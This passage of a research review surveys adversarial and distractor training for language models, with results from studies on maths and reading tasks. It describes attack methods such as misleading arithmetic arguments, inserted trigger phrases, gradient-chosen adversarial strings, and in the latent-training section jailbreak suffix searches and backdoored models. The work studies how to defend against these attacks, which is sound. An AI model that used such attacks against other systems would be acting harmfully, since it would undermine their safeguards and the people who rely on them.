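Hints from the 4-billion-parameter adversary lowered the average scores of models from other companies, from 39.6% to 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and from 78.4% to 73.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. (GPT-5.1 solved only 43% of the AIME 2024 problems without hints, so it presumably ran with little or no extended reasoning.) These models weren't also tested with hints the adversary wrote before its adversarial training, so the drops don't show how much the adversary had learned.

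#### Adversarial arithmetic

In an early attempt at this kind of training, *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (Freeman, Culp and colleagues, 2023) inserted misleading arguments into simple addition questions such as 2 + 2. To generate these arguments, the researchers gave a language model the question and the conclusion that 2 + 2 = 5, and asked it to fill in the argument between them. They kept the arguments that made the target model answer incorrectly. One successful argument added 2 and 2 to get 4, set 4 equal to 5, and concluded that the answer was 5.

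The team then trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning on a single batch of these arguments, so this was fixed-distractor training. Enlarging the batch from 500 to 30,000 examples did not noticeably improve results on new arguments from the same source.

The researchers wrote several new attacks by hand to test the trained model. All had worked almost every time on the original model, and all but one worked less often after training. One attack repeated a false statement such as "Z=10" before asking for the answer. It fooled the original model almost immediately, but fooled the trained model only when the prompt contained thousands of copies.

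But the protection was fragile. The prompts ended either with "Thus, Z=" or with the sum written out, as in "Thus, 2+2=". Switching from the ending used in training to the other one sometimes made an attack more successful and sometimes caused a working attack to fail. The model also began to lose its ability to copy short equations after about 1,000 steps of training. Freeman and colleagues concluded that they could not make the model fully robust.

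They also generated short stories in which the model had to add two quantities. In one version, every sentence mentioned irrelevant objects, such as potatoes that a character was carrying. The stories with these distractors were generally harder, and the model's performance on them did not change during training. Like the GSMIR result, this suggests that learning to resist false arguments doesn't teach a model to ignore irrelevant quantities. The two skills may need separate training examples.

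#### Repeated rounds against a classifier

Arockiaraj and colleagues did generate new triggers during their film-review experiment, in which accuracy under attack rose to 49% over 100 rounds. Their abstract reports a rise from 12% to 48%, but their table of defence results gives a starting point of 3%. The 12% seems to come from a separate experiment with more natural-sounding triggers.

In trial runs of 20 rounds, no setting got accuracy under attack above 23%, less than half of what the best run of 100 rounds achieved. Even after the best run, the search could still find a trigger that made the classifier misclassify about half of the reviews. The experiment did not include a classifier trained on a fixed set of triggers, so it shows that repeated rounds help but not that new triggers are better than more training on old ones.

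#### Does a larger model or a larger budget help?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic study of this contest. It mainly tests classifiers, which sort texts into two categories such as spam and not spam. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. The main attack added ten tokens to the end of each text, using gradients to choose them separately for each one.

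In each round of training, the team generated 200 new attacks against the current model and added them to a pool that kept the attacks from earlier rounds. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

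Those figures hold only for an attacker with a limited budget. When the team gave the attack more computation, its success rate rose smoothly, even against trained models. They therefore asked how much computation the attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spends more on training. Their results follow an approximate power law:

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computation and $D$ the defender's. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to spend four times as much to make the attacker spend twice as much. The exponent was below 1 for every model size in the study, so the attacker had the advantage whenever both sides doubled their spending.

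Attacking larger models took more compute at a given level of defence, although the exponent still didn't rise above 1. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. Larger models also needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of resistance, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher.

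Without adversarial training, size was a much less reliable defence. On the spam task, one model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports similar results from jailbreak attacks on newer models, where greater size protected against some types of attack more than others.

An attacker can also avoid the trained defence by moving the adversarial string. Larger classifiers trained against strings at the end of a text kept most of their resistance when the string appeared 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

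It is uncertain how far these results apply to distractors in maths problems. The strings were gibberish chosen for one text at a time, whereas a distractor has to be readable and leave the answer unchanged, which gives the attacker fewer options. A reasoning model, unlike a classifier, can also notice and correct a mistake before answering. Both differences should favour the defender, but measuring the exponent for distractors would require the same kind of experiment on reasoning tasks, varying both the attacker's and the defender's budgets.

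## Does the protection carry over to triggers the model was not trained on?

Protection sometimes carries over to new triggers, and the variety of the distractors in training seems to matter most. In the oldest experiment, a model trained on distractors that always came last lost nearly all its protection when the distractor came first and contained a new false answer. Training with varied positions and false answers fixed this. The evidence on new types of distractor, such as trivia for a model trained on advice, is much more limited and looks discouraging.

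### Six ways a distractor can be new

Suppose a developer trains a model on problems like Elsa's, always with a sentence such as "Liz has 4 peaches" at the end. A test distractor can differ from that in at least six ways:

| What is new | Example in the test |
|---|---|
| Wording | "There are 9 pears in Tom's bag" |
| Position | Liz's peaches at the start of the problem |
| Type | The remark about cats, the advice about saving, or the question about 175 |
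| Number of distractors | Liz's peaches, Tom's pears and a neighbour's plums together |
| Difficulty | "Last week, Anna had 4 apples", which is easier to mistake for a relevant fact |
| Domain | Liz's peaches in a question about chemistry |

Protection may hold under one of these changes and fail under another. For example, Seirênes helped with exam and science questions but not with school maths. Howe and colleagues' classifiers lost their resistance when the string moved from the end of a text to the beginning.

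### A reading model that learned to skip the last sentence

The classic case comes from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which tested systems that answer a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by copying a few words from it. When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading system correctly answered John Elway. It changed its answer to Jeff Dean when the paragraph ended with an extra sentence about a quarterback of that name who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

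A program drafted these sentences from the question. It swapped names, numbers and some other words for similar or opposite ones, so that the new sentence would not answer the original question. It then took a false answer from a fixed list, using Jeff Dean whenever the answer was a person, and combined it with the altered question to make a statement. For the tests, paid workers corrected the grammar in several versions, and the attack used the version that most hurt the model's performance.

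Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when they read a randomly chosen distractor sentence, so the distractors were not especially confusing to people.

Jia and Liang then trained one of the systems from scratch on the original questions plus copies with a distractor at the end. They compared it with a system trained on the original questions alone:

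| Test | F1, original training | F1, distractor training |
|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end, usual false answers | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the start, new false answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training raised the score by 35.6 points on the familiar distractors but only 4.9 on altered ones, which used Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean as a false answer. Jia and Liang suspected that the system had simply learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers, since both rules worked on every distractor in its training data.

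The protection held when the wording changed slightly. The system trained on the program's raw output because correcting the grammar of every training sentence would have cost too much, but it still did well on the corrected sentences in the test.

### Varying the position and the false answers

Jia and Liang changed two things at once, so their result doesn't show which of them did the damage. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, separated the two with a newer reading system. They trained one copy on the original questions and another with the 2017 distractors, which made up a fifth of its data. For a third copy, they put each distractor at a random point in the paragraph and drew its false answer from all the answers of the same kind in the training set. These are the F1 scores:

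| Test | Original training | Distractors at the end | Varied distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 84.7 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| End, usual false answers | 42.5 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| Start, usual false answers | 41.5 | 52.0 | 77.5 |
| Random position | 40.5 | 59.0 | 76.0 |
| Start, new false answers | 42.0 | 46.9 | 77.1 |

Changing the distractor's position lowered scores much more than changing the false answers. For the copy trained on distractors at the end, moving the distractor to the start lowered the score by 27.6 points, and changing the false answers as well lowered it by another 5.1. When this copy made a mistake with a distractor in a random position, it took its answer from the distractor 77% of the time, so it had not learned to recognise such sentences in general.

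Varied training removed the weakness, but performance was 2.6 points worse on the distractors that the other copy had trained on. However, position and false answers were what varied in this copy's training data, so the tests show that a developer can fix a known weakness but provide less evidence about weaknesses nobody has thought of.

A further comparison does include positions missing from the training data. Wang and Bansal trained four copies that differed only in where the distractors went:

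| Position in training | F1, distractor at the start | F1, distractor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 79.8 | 60.2 |
| End | 52.0 | 79.5 |
| Middle | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| Random | 77.4 | 76.3 |

The copy trained on distractors in the middle of a paragraph also did well when they came at the start or end, although its training data had none there. This is probably because the middle sentence could be the third in one paragraph and the sixth in another, so no simple rule about position would have worked and the copy had to rely more on what the sentences meant.

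Training also requires a model that can tell a distractor from an answer. The distractors often replaced a word with its opposite, such as "domestic" with "foreign", and the numerical word representations of the time didn't capture opposites well. Wang and Bansal added markers showing whether a word had a synonym or an opposite in the other text. The markers raised F1 under distractors by about 2 points, to 44.6, with original training, and from 77.0 to 78.9 with varied distractor training.

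After both changes, only a third of the remaining errors came from the distractor. Nearly two-thirds were on questions the system also got wrong without a distractor.

All of these distractors are altered copies of the question with a false answer. Jia and Liang also had a quite different attack, which searches for the ten words that lower performance the most, without regard to grammar. It cut the average F1 of four systems from 75.7 to 6.7. Wang and Bansal didn't test their retrained systems against it, though it could have shown whether the protection carries over to a new type of distractor.

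### Fine-tuning against the CatAttack phrases

The first version of the CatAttack paper, which studied the remark about cats and other triggers, tested no defences. The revision by Rajeev and colleagues tested two, according to a Weights & Biases summary. Supervised fine-tuning made some models more resistant, but triggers absent from the training data still caused failures. An instruction to ignore unrelated statements reduced error rates but did not eliminate the errors.

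This is the most direct report on the question for reasoning models, but it is hard to interpret. The summary omits the error rates for both defences, the names of the fine-tuned models, and the phrases they were trained on. Its conclusion that fine-tuning "failed to generalize" could describe at least two different results.

In a hypothetical example, fine-tuning cuts errors on the training phrases from 8% to 3%. If errors on new phrases stay at 8%, none of the protection has carried over, but if they fall from 8% to 5%, more than half of it has. New triggers still cause failures in both cases. Even a perfectly protected model would make some errors with new phrases, because it also makes some without any phrase.

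The significance of a failure also depends on how the new trigger differs from the ones used in training. If models trained on the remark about cats failed on a remark about dogs, they had learned little more than to ignore one sentence. Failure on the question about 175 would be less surprising, because Freeman and colleagues' training against false arguments did not help with stories full of irrelevant objects.

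### Leaving one type out

A better test would train on every type of distractor but one and then measure protection against the missing type. With four types (trivia, advice, suggested numbers and extra quantities), the developer trains six copies of the same model:

- four copies, each trained on three of the types, with a different type missing each time
- one copy trained on all four types
- one copy trained on the same problems with no distractors.

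Each copy gets the same number of training problems, so a copy with a missing type gets more examples of the other three. The test phrases should all be worded differently from the training phrases. Otherwise the copy trained on all four types could do well by memorizing phrases, which would make the other copies' protection against their missing types look worse than it is.

For a missing type $t$, let $A_{-t}$ be the accuracy of the copy trained without it, $A_{\text{all}}$ that of the copy trained on all four types, and $A_0$ that of the copy trained without distractors. All three are measured on problems with distractors of type $t$. The share of the protection that carries over is

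$$C_t = \frac{A_{-t} - A_0}{A_{\text{all}} - A_0}$$

Suppose the type left out of training is extra quantities. The copy trained without distractors solves 70% of the problems that contain them, the copy trained on all four types solves 85%, and the copy trained on the other three types solves 73%. Training on the other three types gives 3 of the 15 percentage points gained by training on all four, so $C_t$ is 3/15, or 20%. A value near 100% would mean that training on the other types is almost as good as including this one.

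The CatAttack phrases are too weak to test carry-over on a strong model. Even if training on a type of trigger removed the strongest phrase's entire effect on R1, distinguishing full carry-over from half would take about 5,100 problems per copy of the model. Distractors like those in GSM-NoOp would require far fewer problems.

The trigger types used in training and testing also have to be different enough. Rajeev and colleagues gave their attacker model five examples of additions it might make: extra punctuation, a wrong answer offered for confirmation, a list of possible answers, an unrelated physics formula, and a hint that the problem has several solutions. Three of these make suggestions about the answer, so it isn't surprising that the search found the question about 175. A model trained on "The answer is 4, right?" and tested on the question about 175 faces new wording but arguably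 not a new type, because both suggest an answer.

### Problems built from graphs

Yang and colleagues approached the subject from the other end. Rather than collect distractors, they built school maths problems in which a program knows exactly which facts are relevant. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, starts from a graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second quantity depends on the first. Here is one of the problems, reworded, with the distractors in italics:

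> The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. *The Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets.* The Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. *The number of Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus is the sum of its T&T Supermarkets, its Meat Markets and the Science Park's Zion Markets.* The Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. How many Meat Markets does the Arts Campus have?

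The solution path runs from 3 T&T Supermarkets to 4 Zion Markets to 16 Meat Markets. The benchmark keeps numbers small by taking only the remainder after division by 5, so the correct answer is 1. The number of Seafood Supermarkets depends on quantities in the path, but nothing in the path depends on it, so a solver can find the relevant facts by working backwards from the question.

A program grades the written solution as well as the answer. *Path accuracy* is the share of solutions that use every quantity they need and no others. *Step accuracy* also requires every calculation to be right. In one solution, GPT-4o-mini chose the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4 (modulo 5), so the solution counted towards path accuracy but not step accuracy. Both measures are stricter than ordinary accuracy under distractors, because a model that calculates an irrelevant quantity fails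 even if its answer is right. They also give no credit for lucky guesses, which would be right a fifth of the time when there are five possible answers.

Models without special training did poorly on problems with many distractors. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen reduced step accuracy from 43% to 19% for xAI's Grok 3 Beta and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The paper describes errors as growing roughly as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of 0.49 for Grok at this length. That doesn't fit Grok's figures, because an exponent of 0.49 would multiply its errors by 3.8 over this range, but they rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4.

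### Do hard distractors teach more than mixed ones?

For the training experiments, Yang and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. They compared training on clean problems with training on light, medium and hard distractors and on a mixture of the three levels. The levels refer to the number of distractors. In a two-step problem, light means up to two, medium means three or four, and hard means five or more. These are the step accuracies, in per cent, with the test distractors averaged over all three levels:

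| Training | Up to 15 steps, distractors | Up to 15 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Light | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 78.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

Training on hard distractors produced the best results in every column. On problems of up to 15 steps, it reduced degradation from 46 points with clean training to 4.

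Protection also carried over well between light and hard distractors. On shorter problems, the model trained on light distractors scored 67.2% when tested with light distractors and 60.6% with hard ones. The model trained on hard distractors scored 78.4% with light distractors and 76.3% with hard ones. A model can evidently learn to handle more distractors per problem than its training data contained, though it does better when trained on many.

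Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety, but their experiment can't really support the claim about variety. The mixed set varies only the number of distractors. They all come from the same generator and follow the same sentence patterns. The mixed set also contains fewer distractors than the hard set, so the model gets less training in ignoring them. A test of variety would keep the number constant and change the type, as in the leave-one-type-out test.

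The results for light training suggest another problem. By the published limits, a "light" problem of 11 or more steps contains no distractors, so at those lengths light training should be the same as clean training. Yet the lightly trained model solved only 7.1% of the long clean problems, while the cleanly trained one solved 17.1%. Something other than distractors must have differed between the two, perhaps the way the program built the problems or luck in training. The same factor could have contributed to the lead of the model trained on hard distractors, and the results have no error margins from repeated training runs that would help rule it out.

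### What the longer problems test

Yang and colleagues call problems of 16 to 22 steps "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. They are longer than any problem in training, but their distractors are not new in wording, type or domain. At these lengths, light problems contain no distractors, medium ones contain one, and hard ones contain two or more. Even the best model solved only a fifth of these light problems, so length was the main difficulty and the long problems hardly test resistance to distractors.

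The benefit of distractor training also fades quickly as problems get longer. On 16-step problems, the model with mixed training scored 33.3% under distractors, compared with 22.0% for the model with clean training. On problems with 17 to 22 steps, its lead averaged less than one percentage point.

To improve results on long problems, Yang and colleagues added a search guided by a second model, called a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution as the first model writes it. The search generates several possible next steps, keeps those with the highest scores and continues from them. The process reward model was trained on solutions that a program had checked line by line, marking every line before the first mistake as good and every line from the mistake onwards as bad.

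The search raised step accuracy on long problems by up to 6.3 points. The model trained on medium distractors gained the most, rising from 7.2% to 13.5%, but it was still less accurate than the model trained on hard distractors was without search (18.6%). With search, the model trained on hard distractors reached 24.2%. On shorter problems, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 4.3 points.

These results all come from problem sets with distractors, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding irrelevant quantities rather than catching ordinary mistakes in long calculations. The search also uses more computation, because the model writes several versions of each step. A fair comparison would give the model without search the same amount of computation, for example by letting it write several complete solutions and taking the most common answer.

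### Perturbing activations instead of text

All the training described so far uses distractors written by people or programs, which limits their variety. Latent adversarial training doesn't need written distractors. It alters the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt, and trains the model to respond well anyway. Researchers hope that one change to the activations can stand in for many texts that would have a similar effect inside the model.

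Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two parts. The part $f_\theta$ turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and the part $g_\theta$ turns those activations into a response. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes a bad response $\tilde{y}$ more probable:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

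The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce $L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y\big)$, the loss on the good response $y$ with the change applied. As with embeddings, the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. The team applied the changes at several layers at once, but only at the positions of the prompt's words.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks, backdoors and the removal of unwanted knowledge, but not on distractors. The jailbreak results are encouraging for unseen attacks, because the training included no jailbreak strings. On Llama 3 8B, an attack that searches for a harmful suffix succeeded 27.0% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 1.4% of the time after training with altered activations. But that training also altered the embeddings, and the Llama 3 results include no version with altered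 embeddings alone, so it is unclear how much the inner layers contributed.

The backdoor experiment most closely resembles the problem of unseen triggers because the team assumed that the defender doesn't know the trigger phrase. One backdoored model had an average reward score of −6.95 (higher is better) on prompts containing its trigger. Ordinary DPO raised the score to −1.27, and DPO with latent adversarial training raised it to 2.78. With a different trigger, ordinary DPO didn't help, and the score went from −12.1 to −12.7.

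Distractors would be harder to defend against in one respect, because the wrong answer to a maths problem is different each time, while a defender against backdoors or jailbreaks knows roughly what a bad response looks like. Altering the activations for the whole prompt would also be risky. A change to how the model represents "5 apples" might in effect turn the 5 into a 6, and training would then penalise the model for solving the altered problem correctly.

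One way around this would be to add a harmless sentence to the problem, such as the remark about cats, and alter the activations only at that sentence's words. The attacker would push the model towards answering 16 in Elsa's problem, and training would pull it back to 12. It is unclear whether this would make the model resist real sentences, given Chen and colleagues' poor results with attacks on embeddings.

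### Spotting phrases or judging relevance

If the remark about cats no longer lowers a model's accuracy, the model may have learned to ignore that specific sentence or to identify which facts a problem needs. Accuracy on the triggers used in training is the same in both cases.

Jia and Liang's result is strong evidence that models can learn the shallow rule. The CatAttack summary also suggests this, but it is weak evidence without the error rates. In the Amazon experiment, a model could have learned a similar rule from the standard wording around the inserted tasks.

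GSM-DC provides the best evidence that a model can learn more than surface cues. Its distractors have the same form as the relevant sentences and are mixed among them in random order, so no phrase or position identifies them. For example, T&T Supermarkets can be relevant on one campus and irrelevant on another within the same problem. The model trained on hard distractors still lost only 4 points to distractors on problems of up to 15 steps. It must have learned something about which quantities depend on which, at least for sentences built from these templates.

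The training data probably determine whether a model learns a simple rule for spotting distractors or learns to judge relevance. If a simple rule separates the distractors from everything else, training will tend to produce that rule, since nothing in the loss favours a better one. If no simple rule works, the model has to learn to judge relevance, but only for the kinds of distractor it trains on. For example, a model trained to trace quantities through GSM-DC problems has had no practice at resisting a suggested answer.

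A useful check is to keep the distractor but change the question so that the answer depends on it. If the question about Elsa, Anna and Liz becomes how many pieces of fruit they have altogether, the 4 peaches count and the answer is 5 + 7 + 4 = 16. If Kim earns $4,000 a month and follows the advice to save at least 20%, she saves at least $9,600 a year. A model that judges relevance should do no worse on such problems after training, but one that has learned to skip these sentences will do worse.

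GSM-DC's generator could produce these pairs automatically by keeping a problem's text the same but asking about a quantity that used to be a distractor. For example, the campus problem could ask for the number of Seafood Supermarkets, which is 3 + 4 + 16 = 23, leaving a remainder of 3.

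## What does the training cost on ordinary problems?

Distractor training usually does little harm to performance on ordinary problems. In most of the experiments that allow a comparison, accuracy on problems without distractors changed by less than two percentage points, and in Seirênes it rose. Accuracy fell more when models could handle the training distractors with a crude rule, such as skipping the last sentence. Some models also got worse at tasks missing from their training data, or began to write much longer answers. A trained model may also ignore a fact it needs, which is the least understood risk.

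### Why resistance can reduce clean accuracy

Researchers first studied this loss of accuracy in image classifiers. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave a simple example in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly resistant. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, which are random numbers centred a small distance $\eta$ from zero, on the label's side. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time.

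An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$ can't disguise the strong feature, because it is always +1 or −1 and the shift is small. But the attacker can move the mean of every weak feature to the wrong side of zero, and a classifier that relies on the weak features then gets less than 1% of the attacked inputs right.

A cleverer classifier can't escape the problem. Suppose the label and the strong feature are both +1. After the attack, the input looks exactly like an ordinary input with the label −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Such mismatched inputs make up 5% of the ordinary data, so a classifier with a clean error rate of 1% gets at most a fifth of them wrong. It therefore answers −1 on at least four-fifths of the attacked inputs as well, where −1 is the wrong answer. Its accuracy under attack can't exceed 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, if the strong feature matches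 the label with probability $p$ and the clean error rate is $\delta$,

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, so full resistance in this example lowers clean accuracy by more than four points. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict between clean accuracy and resistance comes from the data itself.

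*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits the error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

$R_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary error rate on clean inputs. $R_{\text{bdy}}$, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the model gets right until the attacker changes them. In the earlier example with triggers A, B and C, the model failed 10 of 100 problems without a trigger and another 22 only when a trigger was added, so the total is 10 + 22 = 32.

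The paper's training method, TRADES, uses a loss with two terms. The first rewards correct answers on clean inputs, and the second pushes the boundary between different answers away from the training examples. The developer chooses the weight of the second term. Both terms are necessary because a model that fails every problem has a boundary error of zero.

Two later papers argue that the conflict can come from having too little data. The first, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), uses a curve-fitting problem in which a single curve fits both the ordinary points and their altered versions. With few points, adversarial training finds a worse curve than ordinary training, but the gap shrinks as the number of points grows.

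People don't need to label the extra data points. In *robust self-training*, an ordinary model labels new data, and the resistant model then trains on those labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that this eliminates the conflict between accuracy and resistance in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, robust self-training improved both clean accuracy and resistance over ordinary adversarial training at every size of training set. This doesn't show that its clean accuracy matched that of a model with no adversarial training.

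### Does the conflict exist for distractors?

The impossibility argument of Tsipras and colleagues applies only if an attacker can make one input look like an ordinary input with a different answer. By definition, a distractor can't do that, so a model could in principle solve Elsa's problem both with and without Liz's peaches.

In practice, adversarial training can still lower accuracy on ordinary problems. Tsipras and colleagues point out that a model may rely on fragile features even when a perfect solution exists, and then lose accuracy when training removes those features. In school maths, the fragile feature could be the habit of using every number in the problem. A model that loses this habit before it learns to judge which numbers are relevant will do worse on ordinary problems. A larger model, or one trained on more examples, should lose less accuracy.

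The conflict also arises if a supposed distractor changes the answer, as 6% did in the sample graded by Anantheswaran and colleagues. If the same share holds for the 1,926 training problems, training originally rewarded the model for a wrong answer on more than 100 of them.

A developer could adapt robust self-training to distractors by having the original model solve a new problem without a distractor, then adding a distractor to the problem and training on the same solution. This needs no answer key, but the model's own mistakes would become training targets.

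### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned the cost on ordinary inputs into a diagnostic tool. They took a trained model, fine-tuned it on a small number of difficult examples, and tested it again on both the original and the difficult test sets. They distinguished three outcomes:

1. The model does well on both sets. The original training data probably lacked variety, and a few examples filled the gap.
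2. Neither score changes much. The model probably can't learn what the difficult examples require, at least from so few of them.
3. The score on the original set falls, whatever happens on the difficult set. The two sets differ in some way that makes the model worse at one as it adapts to the other.

Two of their difficult sets contained what were, in effect, distractor triggers. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the second sentence had either "and true is true" or "and false is not true" added to it. One model needed only 100 examples of either kind, less than 0.03% of its original training data, to close over 90% of the gap without getting worse at ordinary problems. This is the first outcome, and the best one for a developer.

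The distractors of Jia and Liang produced the third outcome. After fine-tuning on 400 of their examples, a reading system recovered more than 60% of the lost performance, but its score on ordinary questions fell by 7%. A second system showed the same trend. Like Jia and Liang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the training teaches systems to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph, which may hold the answer when the paragraph is an ordinary one.

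A set of numerical questions shows how such rules arise. Fine-tuning on 100 examples closed the entire gap for one model, which can hardly have learned arithmetic from so few. In 35% of the examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those examples had the same label. Three rules of this kind were enough to score over 80%. The models' accuracy on ordinary sentences dropped substantially after fine-tuning.

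*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) tested a model that checks statements against tables. Fine-tuning it on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its results on similar examples but again reduced its accuracy on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses this loss of accuracy in question answering, where the suspected cause is overfitting to quirks of the difficult examples, and proposes changes to the fine-tuning method.

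### What the training studies report

The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, or F1 for the two reading experiments. If a study includes a copy of the model trained without distractors, that copy is the baseline.

| Experiment | Clean test | Baseline | Baseline score | After distractor training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang | Reading | Trained without distractors | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Wang and Bansal | Reading | Trained without distractors | 84.7 | 83.5 |
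| Anantheswaran and colleagues, five models | Simple maths | Trained without distractors | 68.9 | 68.4 |
| Same | Complex maths | Trained without distractors | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Maths, up to 15 steps | Trained without distractors | 82.0 | 67.3 to 82.3 |
| Seirênes, Qwen3-4B | Seven maths sets | Best ordinary RLVR | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| Amazon, Qwen-3-8B | Average of five tests | Before training | 78.0 | 76.7 |
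| Amazon, Qwen-3-4B | Same | Before training | 76.4 | 76.0 |
| Amazon, Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Same | Before training | 59.6 | 59.3 |
| Amazon, DeepSeek-Llama-8B | Same | Before training | 58.7 | 59.7 |
| Arockiaraj and colleagues | Film reviews | Before training | 82.5 | 78.0 to 83.9 |
| Freeman and colleagues | Various | – | No overall score | No overall score |
| Rajeev and colleagues (summary) | – | – | Not reported | Not reported |

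Yang and colleagues' low figure comes from training on light distractors, and something other than the distractors seems to have caused it. Their model trained on hard distractors lost no performance on ordinary problems.

In the Amazon experiment, tool use got worse in all four models, by 1.0 to 4.0 points, which the averages don't show. The training prompts didn't cover tool use, so forgetting is a likely cause. Tool use improved slightly in every model after DPO alone, but it got worse in every model after SFT alone, and adding DPO to SFT lowered it a little further. SFT therefore caused most of the loss, though it also provided most of the protection.

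Outside maths, on the exam and science questions, Seirênes reports only degradation, not the accuracies with and without distractors, so the improvement there could hide a drop in clean accuracy.

The film-review scores are also less informative than they look, because Arockiaraj and colleagues measured accuracy only on reviews of the class under attack, which in this experiment was the negative class. A classifier that had simply become more likely to answer "negative" would have scored better both with and without triggers. Any resulting loss of accuracy would appear only on positive reviews, which the defence results don't include.

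Freeman and colleagues tracked side effects on other tasks while they trained their model to resist false arguments about sums. Its accuracy on ordinary word problems didn't change, and it got better at recognising unusually worded requests for a sum, even with larger numbers than those in training. Its scores on most general language tasks fell slightly or stayed level, but they fell sharply on two, one of which involves guessing a film from a row of emoji.

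Stopping early can avoid some of this damage. The model lost its ability to copy equations around step 1,000, after its progress on the training task had already slowed, so the team tested new attacks on versions from step 800. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 30,000 examples also delayed the loss of this ability by about 500 steps.

### Does mixing in clean problems help?

The two experiments with Jia and Liang's distractors suggest that keeping ordinary problems in the training data limits the loss of performance on them. Fine-tuning on distractor examples alone reduced ordinary performance by 7%, whereas training from scratch on a mixture of original and altered examples lowered it by only 0.7 points. The experiments also differed in the amount of data, so the mixture may not explain the whole difference.

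In school maths, training on problems with distractors did little damage to accuracy on clean problems, so mixing in clean problems had little to repair. The model copies that Anantheswaran and colleagues trained on both kinds of problem averaged 69.1% on simple clean problems and 45.9% on complex ones, within a point of the copies trained on clean problems alone. However, they lost most of the protection against distractors. For images, Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy still fell when every training batch included unaltered images.

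Distractors may not need to make up a large share of the training data. Freeman and colleagues varied the proportion of their examples that argued for a wrong sum. Above a certain minimum, the proportion made little difference to the final result, but below it the model took much longer to learn to resist. The remaining examples also contained arguments, but for the *right* sum, so a model trained on this mixture has to judge each argument and can't do well by distrusting them all.

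Seirênes uses as many attempts for each clean update as for each hinted one, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a version without the clean updates, so it is unknown how much those updates contribute to the gains.

### Ignoring a fact that matters

A model that has learned to discard odd sentences may discard a necessary one. A small change to a problem can make an irrelevant detail necessary. In one problem from the test set of Anantheswaran and colleagues, a toy shop has 24 stuffed bears that weigh a pound each and puts six on each shelf. A shelf can hold ten pounds. The weights don't matter, because six bears weigh only six pounds, and the answer is four shelves. If each bear weighed two pounds, a shelf could hold only five, and the shop would need five shelves.

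Their training data could encourage this mistake. The irrelevant quantities in it have units of their own, so a model could learn to discard any quantity whose unit differs from the answer's. That rule would fail whenever a problem asks for a cost and gives a weight and a price per kilogram.

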